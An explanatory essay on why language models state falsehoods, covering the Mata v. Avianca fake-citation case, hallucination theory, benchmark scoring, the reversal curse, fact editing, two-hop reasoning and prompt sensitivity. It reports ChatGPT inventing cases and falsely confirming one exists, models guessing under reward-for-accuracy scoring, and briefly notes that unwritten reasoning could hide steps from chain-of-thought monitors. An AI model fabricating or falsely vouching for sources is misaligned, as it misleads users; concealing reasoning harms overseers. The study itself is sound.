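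A separate poll, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, was online by June 2026. Of 35 models, 22 chose to walk and 12 to drive. It covered a different selection of models, including small ones like GPT-5.4 Mini, so it can't show whether models had improved since the first test. By then the question and its answer were also widely available online, so a model that now answers "drive" may have learned only this one example, as with the r's in "strawberry". Asking whether to walk or drive to the garage next door for an oil change would be more informative.

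## Invented court cases and why models state falsehoods

A made-up fact is harder to notice than obviously bad advice, such as walking to a car wash, especially when the fact comes with a case name, a docket number and the names of real judges.

### Mata v. Avianca

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, and they needed earlier court decisions to support this.

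The judge, P. Kevin Castel, described what happened next in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023). Steven Schwartz, who did the research, normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". His first prompt told it to argue that the bankruptcy paused the time limit for suing. ChatGPT did so without citing any cases. Schwartz then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, and in Castel's words "the chatbot complied by making them up".

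Six of the decisions the lawyers cited did not exist. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, named three real federal judges and had the docket number of an unrelated case. It started as a claim over the death of a George Scaria Varghese and turned into a complaint by an Anish Varghese, who had missed a flight because of overbooking. It also cited other decisions, some invented and some real. Another fake, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as a precedent.

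Avianca's lawyers told the court in March 2023 that they couldn't find most of the cases. Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* and couldn't find it either, but he testified that he thought ChatGPT must have got it from somewhere. When the court demanded copies, his colleague Peter LoDuca, who had signed the filing, submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. This was a poor check because the same model had produced both the case and the confirmation without looking anything up.

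Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, including by making false and misleading statements after Avianca and the court had questioned the cases. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for research.

### More than 2,000 court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, collects such cases in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It contained 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 17 May 2026 it had 1,455. The company Vaquill found 2,184 on the list as of 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. The database has therefore grown by about five cases a day since May, up from about three a day in the second half of 2025. Most of the cases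 involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

These numbers don't show how often models invent cases. Charlotin includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on made-up material, with a few exceptions, so fakes that nobody noticed are missing. The list could also grow while the models improve, because more people use them. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

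### What counts as a hallucination

Hallucinations, the plausible but false or unsupported statements that models present as fact, come in several kinds with different causes and remedies.

Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the text that the user supplied, as when a summary moves a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, class miscounted letters as intrinsic because the word is in the prompt. They asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3.

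Extrinsic hallucinations contradict the training data or the outside world. *Varghese* is one, since nothing in Schwartz's prompts contradicted it. Someone has to check a court database to find out that it's false.

A model can also repeat a falsehood that many people believe. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested this in *TruthfulQA* (2021) with 817 questions that invite a popular misconception, such as "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" The best version of GPT-3 answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse, probably because they had learned the misconceptions better. Most developers have since trained their models on human feedback, which according to Kalai and colleagues has reduced such errors. The questions have also been online for five years, so a high score today may partly reflect memorized answers.

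### Writing a true sentence and recognizing one

False statements in the training data can't explain every false statement a model makes. Kalai and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, and the training data probably didn't give any of those three dates for it.

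They argue that pretraining would produce such errors even if every sentence in the training data were true. Their reasoning is that writing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. A model that can't tell which of 365 dates is someone's birthday can't reliably write the right one. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

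To make this precise, they divide all the plausible texts of some kind into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. They then imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as they occur in the training data, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. If it gives a text a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, that counts as judging the text valid. Otherwise it counts as judging it invalid. The theorem is:

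err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of items that the model misjudges in the test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures one kind of miscalibration. Take all the texts that the model judges valid. δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives them and the probability that they have in the training distribution.

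Suppose someone's birthday never appeared in the training data. There are 365 possible statements, one true and 364 false, and a model with no information gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies them all as invalid. It classifies the false half of the test correctly and the true half incorrectly, so err_iiv is 1/2. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often the model would be wrong if it picked a date at random.

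The proof considers the two ways a model can misjudge a text. If the model judges an error valid, it has given that error a fairly high probability, so it will sometimes write it. If it judges many valid texts invalid, it has given them low probabilities. But a calibrated model must still give low-probability texts as a group about as much probability as they have in the training distribution. Valid texts are a small share of that group and can account for only a little of that probability, so the rest goes to errors.

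The result therefore depends on δ being small. Pretraining tends to make it small, because the training penalty, −ln *p*, is lowest when the model's probabilities match the text. If a model gave a whole group of texts too much probability, scaling down that group's probabilities would reduce the penalty.

### Facts that appear only once

Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears in many places. Other people's birthdays may appear only in an obituary, or nowhere. For facts like these, with no pattern to learn, Kalai and colleagues prove a second bound, which holds with at least 99% probability:

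err ≥ sr − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and |*E*| is the number of wrong answers to each question, or the smallest such number if it varies. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The guaranteed minimum error rate can be well below 20% when there is little data. With 364 wrong dates and δ at zero, the correction terms take about one percentage point off the 20% if there are a billion examples. With a million examples, they take off about 12 points, leaving about 8%.

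The link between facts the model has seen only once and its mistakes rests on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much one has yet to see. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear once, about a fifth of birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays aren't in the data. The bound comes from those missing birthdays, not from the ones that appear once, which the model may well have learned.

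The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users ask about the same people, in the same proportions, as the training data do. Kalai and colleagues call the last assumption unrealistic, but they expect even more errors where it fails. The proof also assumes that facts have no pattern. Where they do have one, a model could have an error rate below the bound. For example, it can often guess someone's native language from their name. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments largely confirm the link between the singleton rate and hallucination.

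The singleton rate doesn't explain fake references well, because authors and publishers advertise their work, so an article's title usually appears in several places. Yet models have often made up references. William Walters and Esther Isabelle Wilder (2023) had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 citations. They found that 55% of the works cited by GPT-3.5 and 18% of those cited by GPT-4 did not exist. Both models are long out of date, and a wider retest of published findings on newer models includes citations.

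Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They attribute it to neural networks being less reliable than databases at storing titles, even titles that were in the training data. More generally, a model can make errors because its design is unsuited to a pattern that does exist. Their example is the language models of the 1980s and 1990s that predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of" to predict the next word, so it can't distinguish whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the "she" and "he" versions of the sentence are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time.

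Schwartz's prompts added another difficulty, because he asked for decisions that supported a particular argument and there may have been none. In that case, the only correct reply was that ChatGPT could not name one.

### Why guessing pays

Training after pretraining could teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues think the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gets 0.1 points on average if it guesses and none if it abstains, so guessing always gives it a higher expected score. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave very little.

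They illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | none | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | none | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without instructions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. But when both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. So o4-mini's lead came from guessing more often, and it doesn't seem to reflect greater knowledge.

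The obvious remedy is to take off points for wrong answers, as some school and university entrance exams do. Kalai and colleagues also want each question to include the penalty, so that the model can take it into account. Each question would instruct the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

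For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 version of the paper gives it as 2, which is a slip.) A model that is 60% sure of its answer can expect

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

points from answering, so it should abstain. One that is 90% sure can expect

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6

points, so it should answer. At exactly 75% the expected score is zero, and it makes no difference. This assumes that the model's confidence is accurate. If it feels 90% sure but is right only 60% of the time, it will answer and lose points.

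### Testing the penalties

In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answer every SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the model abstained. This works because made-up details tend to change from one attempt to the next, as Kalai's birthday did.

The check reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to about 14%, and its right answers from 49% to 42%. Most people would accept that trade when looking up a legal precedent. But on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, GPT-5 would have dropped seven points, and the other three models would have lost points too. Under a stated scoring rule that took off a point for each wrong answer, all four models scored higher with the check.

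Explaining the scoring rule in the prompt also raised scores without the check. With a one-point penalty, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Both models could evidently hold back some bad guesses when the prompt gave them a reason to.

They could not do so reliably. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the rule. They would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question. Better incentives are therefore not enough, because a model also has to estimate how likely it is to be right. Models seem to contain some of the information needed for that estimate, since researchers can partly predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer is correct.

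Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, can get worse after pretraining. OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Good calibration doesn't prevent hallucination, because a model that gave only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, would be perfectly calibrated.

Kalai and colleagues changed the prompts and scoring of finished models, so their experiment doesn't directly test the plausible claim that benchmarks make hallucination persist. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without a penalty for wrong answers, and compare the results. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state how confident they want a model to be, and that a three-way choice between right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out useful replies like "I would guess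 that...".

### Are hallucinations inevitable?

Several writers, including Xu and colleagues in 2024, have argued that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues disagree and describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

This is consistent with their own theorem because of δ. Suppose a model always answers "I don't know" when asked for the unknown birthday. If the training data always gave a date there, the model puts all its probability on a reply that never occurs in the data. δ is then 1, the right-hand side of the formula is negative, and the theorem no longer implies any errors. It implies them only for models whose probabilities stay close to those of the training text. Base models, which have only been through pretraining, do stay close, but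 assistants don't have to.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* draws the same conclusion, and adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. The system with the database and the calculator avoids errors by answering so few questions that it is almost useless, so the practical question is how many right answers a model must give up to avoid wrong ones.

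### Current scores on AA-Omniscience

The testing company Artificial Analysis tries to measure both sides of this trade-off. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that when the benchmark came out in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

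The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy. It reports three main figures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting leads with 79%.
- **The net score** rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores refusals. It runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads here too, with 67.
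- **The hallucination rate** is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest rate, at 4%.

The last figure is a share of the questions Gemini failed to answer correctly, not of all its answers. Gemini gave a wrong answer to 4% of those questions and a partial answer or none to the rest.

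The difference is large for Claude Fable 5.2. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as the scale implies, the model answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Those wrong answers make up more than half of the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly, so its hallucination rate must be above 50%. Even the model with the best overall score therefore gives a wrong answer more than half the time when it doesn't give the right one.

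A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it can answer few questions and declines the rest. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably declines most of the questions. A model that declined all of them would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0.

Contamination doesn't seem to explain the high scores. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps others private, and across 86 models the average net scores on the two sets of questions differed by only 0.2 points.

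### What retrieval repairs

Many assistants now use retrieval, which means they look up documents before they answer. Retrieval helps most with rare facts, because the model doesn't need to have learned them in training. A search for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* in a court database would have found nothing.

The benchmark *HalluHard* (2026) gives an idea of how much web search helps. It consists of 950 conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, each with several rounds of questions, so an early mistake can affect later answers. To check an answer, a second model follows the citations and reads the full sources, including PDFs. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in slightly more than 30% with it. GPT-5.2, in its reasoning mode and with web search, also hallucinated in about 30%.

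These rates aren't comparable with those from AA-Omniscience, which uses single questions and divides by a different total. *HalluHard* is deliberately difficult, and both companies have since released newer models. Still, web search removed only about half of Claude's errors.

Specialized legal software also hallucinates. A 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that use retrieval, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

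One reason is that the search may find nothing useful. Kalai and colleagues point out that if wrong answers carry no penalty, the model then has the same incentive to guess as before. Retrieval also doesn't help with tasks like counting the letters in a word, where the model already has the text it needs.

A model can also misreport a real document, as had already happened in *Mata v. Avianca*. Charlotin records ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases there. *Varghese* cited a real Supreme Court case, *Begier v. I.R.S.*, which Castel found did not discuss the bankruptcy rule at issue. A search for the case name would have confirmed that it exists, but only someone who read the decision would have noticed that it was irrelevant.

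## Facts that a model can recall in only one direction

Language models can fail to recall a fact they have learned if a question reverses the order in which they learned it. Someone who reads that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was, but *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models trained on statements of this form often can't.

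### Training GPT-3 on invented celebrities

The researchers had GPT-4 invent celebrities so that GPT-3 could not have seen the facts before. Thirty facts put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Another thirty put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each of these facts came in 30 wordings, all in the same order. A third group of thirty appeared in both orders, which gave GPT-3 a chance to learn that such facts can be reversed.

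After fine-tuning GPT-3 on these sentences, they asked about the first two groups in new wordings:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly due to strict marking, since a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

GPT-3 could score zero and still have learned something, because training might have moved the right name from its thousandth most likely answer to its second. So Berglund and colleagues compared the probability GPT-3 gave the right name with the probability it gave a random name from the training set. They found no detectable difference in any of 12 training runs, which covered four sizes of GPT-3. Training a small GPT-3 on a dataset about ten times larger didn't help, and the Llama model they tried had the same problem.

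Yet GPT-3 can reverse a fact stated in its prompt, but not one stored only in its parameters. When the prompt contained "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and three solved examples, the full-sized model named the director every time. Even the smallest version, with 350 million parameters, was at least 96% accurate in either direction.

### Tom Cruise's mother

The researchers then tested GPT-4 on real people, asking it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named 79% of the parents, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they asked for a child of each of those parents, GPT-4 named the celebrity in only 33% of cases. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but did not name Tom Cruise when asked for her son.

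The 33% comes from lenient scoring, which counted one right answer in ten tries as a success. A chart in the same paper shows 28%, apparently the average per try. All the parents in the test were ones GPT-4 had itself just named.

This is still weaker evidence than the test with invented celebrities, because the researchers didn't know what text GPT-4 was trained on. GPT-4's training might also have made it reluctant to discuss private individuals, although Llama models without that kind of training showed the same gap. People would probably do badly too, since a fan who can name a film star's mother may not recognize the mother's name when they see it. Berglund and colleagues note that people also find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards, but they know of no human effect as stark as the one in GPT-3.

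Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, removed one character from common four-character Chinese idioms and asked GPT-4 to restore it. It got 90.6% right when the last character was missing and 17.6% when the first was missing. Allen-Zhu and Li expect many people who went to high school in China to find this easy. They also trained models from scratch on invented biographies, and these models almost never identified a person from the details of their life, so the failure is not caused only by fine-tuning.

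### Why the order matters

Because GPT-3 reads from left to right, training on the sentence about Daphne Barrington raises this probability:

*P*("A Journey Through Time", given "Daphne Barrington is the director of")

The reversed question depends on a different one:

*P*("Daphne Barrington", given "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is")

Training on the first sentence need not change the second probability. Similarly, a phone book is sorted by name, so finding the owner of a number means reading through the whole book.

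Berglund and colleagues suggest that training might change how the model represents "Daphne Barrington", so that the name leads to the film, without also changing how it represents the film, so that the film leads back to the name. The second change would make sense, but the size and direction of each adjustment depend only on how well the model predicted the training sentence, and predicting that sentence never required getting from the film to the name.

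In ordinary text, a fact that appears in one order is more likely to appear in the other, so a good learner that saw one order would raise the probability of both. GPT-3 didn't do this in these experiments, even though a third of the invented celebrities appeared in both orders.

### The word "is" and multiple-choice questions

Each description in the experiment was meant to fit only one person, so "A is B" should also mean "B is A". The experiment is therefore unaffected by the common objection that such statements often can't be reversed, as with "an apple is red", though this is a fair criticism of the slogan.

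A stronger objection is that language models learn what people write, not what follows logically. If people always put the name first, a model should assign the other order a low probability. Berglund and colleagues accept that they can't directly test what a model has inferred. But their prompts included questions like "Who is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'?" The answer has to be a name, and there is no reason for a random name to be as likely as the right one.

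The format of the test matters more. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six open models on the same kind of facts and added multiple-choice questions to the test. Models that had learned the name before the description scored below 4% when they had to produce the name from the description, but 65–78% when they could choose from four names.

Models that learned facts with the description first scored 85–94% when they had to produce the name, but only 22–31% when they had to choose it from a list, where guessing would give 25%.

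Lin and colleagues attribute both results to the models' habit of starting from names. When asked to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the models mostly wrote facts that began with a name. A model that has learned "Daphne Barrington is the director of..." can take each name on the list, recall its description and compare it with the question. If the model learned the fact with the description first, it can't recall the description from the name. So the multiple-choice test shows that the models can use the connection between a name and a description, but because the test supplies the name, they don't have to recall it from the description.

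### Training in both directions

If the order of the training text causes the problem, adding text in the opposite order should solve it. Allen-Zhu and Li found that their models could identify people from their details only if the training data put those details before the name. They suggest rewriting some training documents in reverse. Other teams train on reversed copies of the text.

Another solution is to use a model that reads in both directions. BERT does this, and so do masked diffusion models, newer text generators that learn by restoring words hidden anywhere in a passage. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) is one of several works that report fewer reversal failures in such models.

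Models don't seem to store a fact once and recall it in both directions, however. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared training methods on four reversal tests. A method worked only if it sometimes hid the name and made the model predict it. Their measurements inside the models were consistent with two separate entries for each fact, one for each direction. This suggests that these methods teach the model the second direction but don't get it to infer one direction from the other.

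This weakness may matter little in practice. Well-known facts are likely to appear online in both orders, which Berglund and colleagues think may hide the problem, and an assistant with web search can look up Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Models released after GPT-4 still had the weakness. Allen-Zhu and Li report that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 failed on backward questions in October 2024, and that their examples of such failures also held for Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

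### Where a model keeps its facts

A language model's knowledge is spread over its parameters, and the same parameters help to store many facts, so there is no list of facts that someone could open and correct. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find which parts of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, contribute most when it recalls a fact.

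Their method, causal tracing, runs the same prompt three times. On the first run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the researchers record all its internal values. On the second, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and the model usually no longer predicts "Seattle". On the third, they keep the noise but restore the recorded values at one token in one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those values helped produce the answer.

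Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the values at the last token of the subject, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. Meng and colleagues concluded that the blocks in the middle layers take in a subject and output what the model has learned about it, and that later layers copy this to the end of the prompt for use in the answer.

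### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

To test this idea, they changed a fact by hand. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one table of parameters, *W*, as a memory that turns a key into a value. The key *k* is the pattern that stands for "Space Needle" at that point in the network. The researchers search for a value *v* that makes the model answer "Paris", and then replace *W* with

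*W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying the new table by *k* gives *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*), which equals the intended value, *v*. *C* records which keys tend to occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and including it minimizes the disturbance to other memories.

Meng and colleagues tried this on 7,500 false statements. After an edit, GPT-2 XL almost always preferred the false answer to the true one, and it still did in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the model preferred the original answer in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before any editing. Ordinary fine-tuning on the false statement reduced that figure to 40.4%.

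After an edit to GPT-2 XL changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. It still gave the same field as before for the physicist Robert Millikan.

But an edit works in only one direction. Editing a model to place the Space Needle in Paris does not change its answer when someone asks for the iconic landmark in Seattle, and correcting that takes a second edit. ROME sets the answer to one kind of question about one subject and has no step that works out what else would have to change, so other related facts can stay the same too. For example, if the Space Needle were in Paris, it would no longer be in the United States and visitors would pay in euros, but the edited model may not reflect either change. Meng and colleagues also warn that an edited model will fill gaps with plausible guesses,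 such as Curie's vaccine.

The successful edits don't establish that causal tracing had found where the facts are. The edits worked best in the middle layers, roughly where tracing had pointed, but this match is between averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that researchers can't work out where to edit a fact by locating it. A successful edit shows that changing those parameters is enough to change the answer, not that they are the best place to edit or that a change elsewhere would have failed. Researchers still use ROME, but they don't necessarily trace anything first. *CounterMoral* (2026), which applies ROME to moral judgements, edits a default layer chosen by the software.

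### Rare facts and outdated ones

A model can also store a fact in a form that it can't use. Allen-Zhu and Li describe earlier experiments in which models trained on invented biographies struggled to answer simple questions about them, such as where a person was born. The models did better when the training data told each biography in several ways, with the details in different orders. A rare fact, such as a birthday mentioned in a single obituary, appears in only one wording and one order, so a model may learn it and still fail to answer a question about it.

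Models can also lack recent facts, because pretraining uses text collected only up to a certain date, the training cut-off. A search tool or the prompt can supply later facts. Even for facts that changed before the cut-off, a model may give an outdated answer, because the training data contains old documents alongside the newer ones that contradict them. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested eight models on 512 medical questions whose answers had changed as new research reviews appeared, and found that all eight had memorized outdated answers to some extent.

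### Joining two facts without writing anything down

Some questions require two facts. To name the wife of the singer of "Imagine", a model has to recall that John Lennon sang it and then that he was married to Yoko Ono. Models do this well in a chain of thought, but have much more difficulty when they must answer at once.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts like "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They also trained the models on 450 examples of the combined question, such as where Russ's spouse was born, and kept another 243 for testing. The models could recall the separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps, but without written steps they did no better than chance. They sometimes succeeded without written steps if both facts had appeared in the same training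 document or were in the prompt.

Balesni and colleagues concluded that language models lacked a general ability to combine facts without writing out the steps, and suggested that this might be a fundamental limitation. They withdrew that claim in a revised version, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, after a new experiment in which only the first fact was invented, such as someone's favorite programming language. The second was real, such as who created that language. Llama 3 8B answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly, nearly a third of the roughly 65% for which it knew the second fact.

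The researchers don't know why one real fact makes such a difference. The order of the network's layers doesn't seem to explain it. A network goes through its layers in order, so it would have to look up the first fact in an earlier layer than the second. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy would be near 50%, not zero. Forcing the model to store the facts in the right order didn't help either.

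Researchers now suspect that models struggle to join two facts silently because of a problem like the one behind the reversal curse. "Hay" is an output when the model learns whom Russ married but an input when it learns where Hay was born, and the network may represent the two differently. Writing the name down solves this, because the output then becomes an input. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* supports a related idea, that a model must learn each fact twice to join facts without writing out the intermediate step.

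More training helps, but when Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, the data the models needed grew exponentially with the number of reasoning steps.

Large models have nevertheless become much better at combining facts without writing out the steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports a test with questions like which element has the atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death (radon, because he died at 86). GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly without written steps, Claude Opus 4 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. Gemini also answered 34% of the three-step questions correctly, but no model did much better than chance on four steps. The Gemini results are less certain because users can't switch off its reasoning. The test counted any answer with visible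 reasoning as wrong, but some hidden reasoning may have gone undetected.

Part of the improvement came from adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These numbers contain no information about Tesla or radon, but they give the model more tokens to process before it answers. Without them, Gemini scored 46% on two-step questions.

Reasoning models normally write out their steps, so most users will rarely notice this weakness. It matters more to researchers who want to supervise AI systems by reading their chains of thought, because a model that can combine facts without writing out the steps can leave some of its reasoning out.

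## School mathematics problems with the details changed

A model's answer can also change when someone asks the same question in different words. This differs from asking for Tom Cruise's mother and then for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, which are two different questions.

A model is consistent if it gives the same answer to questions with the same meaning and its answers don't contradict each other. This definition follows *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022). A model that completes "Dante was born in ___" with "Florence" should complete "The birthplace of Dante is ___" the same way, and it shouldn't also give France as his country of birth. A consistent model can still be wrong, for example by answering "Rome" every time. But if a question has only one right answer and a model gives two different answers, at least one must be wrong.

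### Rewording facts and reformatting prompts

Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether BERT gives the same answer when a prompt is reworded. They took 38 kinds of fact from LAMA, the gap-filling test, and wrote 328 sentence patterns for them, an average of eight to nine for each kind. As *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) explains, the consistency score covers only facts with a single right answer, and the model chooses from a limited list of candidates. Even so, consistency was generally low. RoBERTa and ALBERT, two successors that beat BERT at other tasks, were less consistent than BERT.

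The multilingual version of the test covers 45 more languages, and models were much less consistent in them than in English. Poor translations may account for some of this, since the test was machine-translated and people reviewed the translations for only 11 of the languages.

Even smaller changes can make later models give wrong answers. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) kept the words of its prompts and varied only the formatting, such as "Question:" or "QUESTION -". The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Typical gaps were smaller, but the sensitivity remained in larger models, with more solved examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning on instructions. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so a benchmark that uses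 a single format can rank two models in the wrong order.

### Toys, phone calls and kiwis

The best-known test of this kind uses school mathematics. GSM8K is a benchmark of more than 8,000 word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By 2024 the best models solved about 95% of its test questions, but the questions were so widely available that their presence in training data could have inflated the scores.

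In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) therefore turned 100 of the problems into templates. In one problem, 31 of 62 toys are building blocks, 8 are stuffed animals, 9 are stacking rings and the rest are bouncy balls, so there are 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14 bouncy balls. The template replaces the names and numbers with variables and adds conditions to keep the answer sensible, such as requiring a whole number. The researchers, most of whom worked at Apple, generated 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models on them.

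They also made some problems harder. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. The hardest version lowers the price to $0.30 after 25 minutes and takes 25% off any bill above $10:

(10 × 0.60 + 15 × 0.50 + 35 × 0.30) × 0.75 = $18

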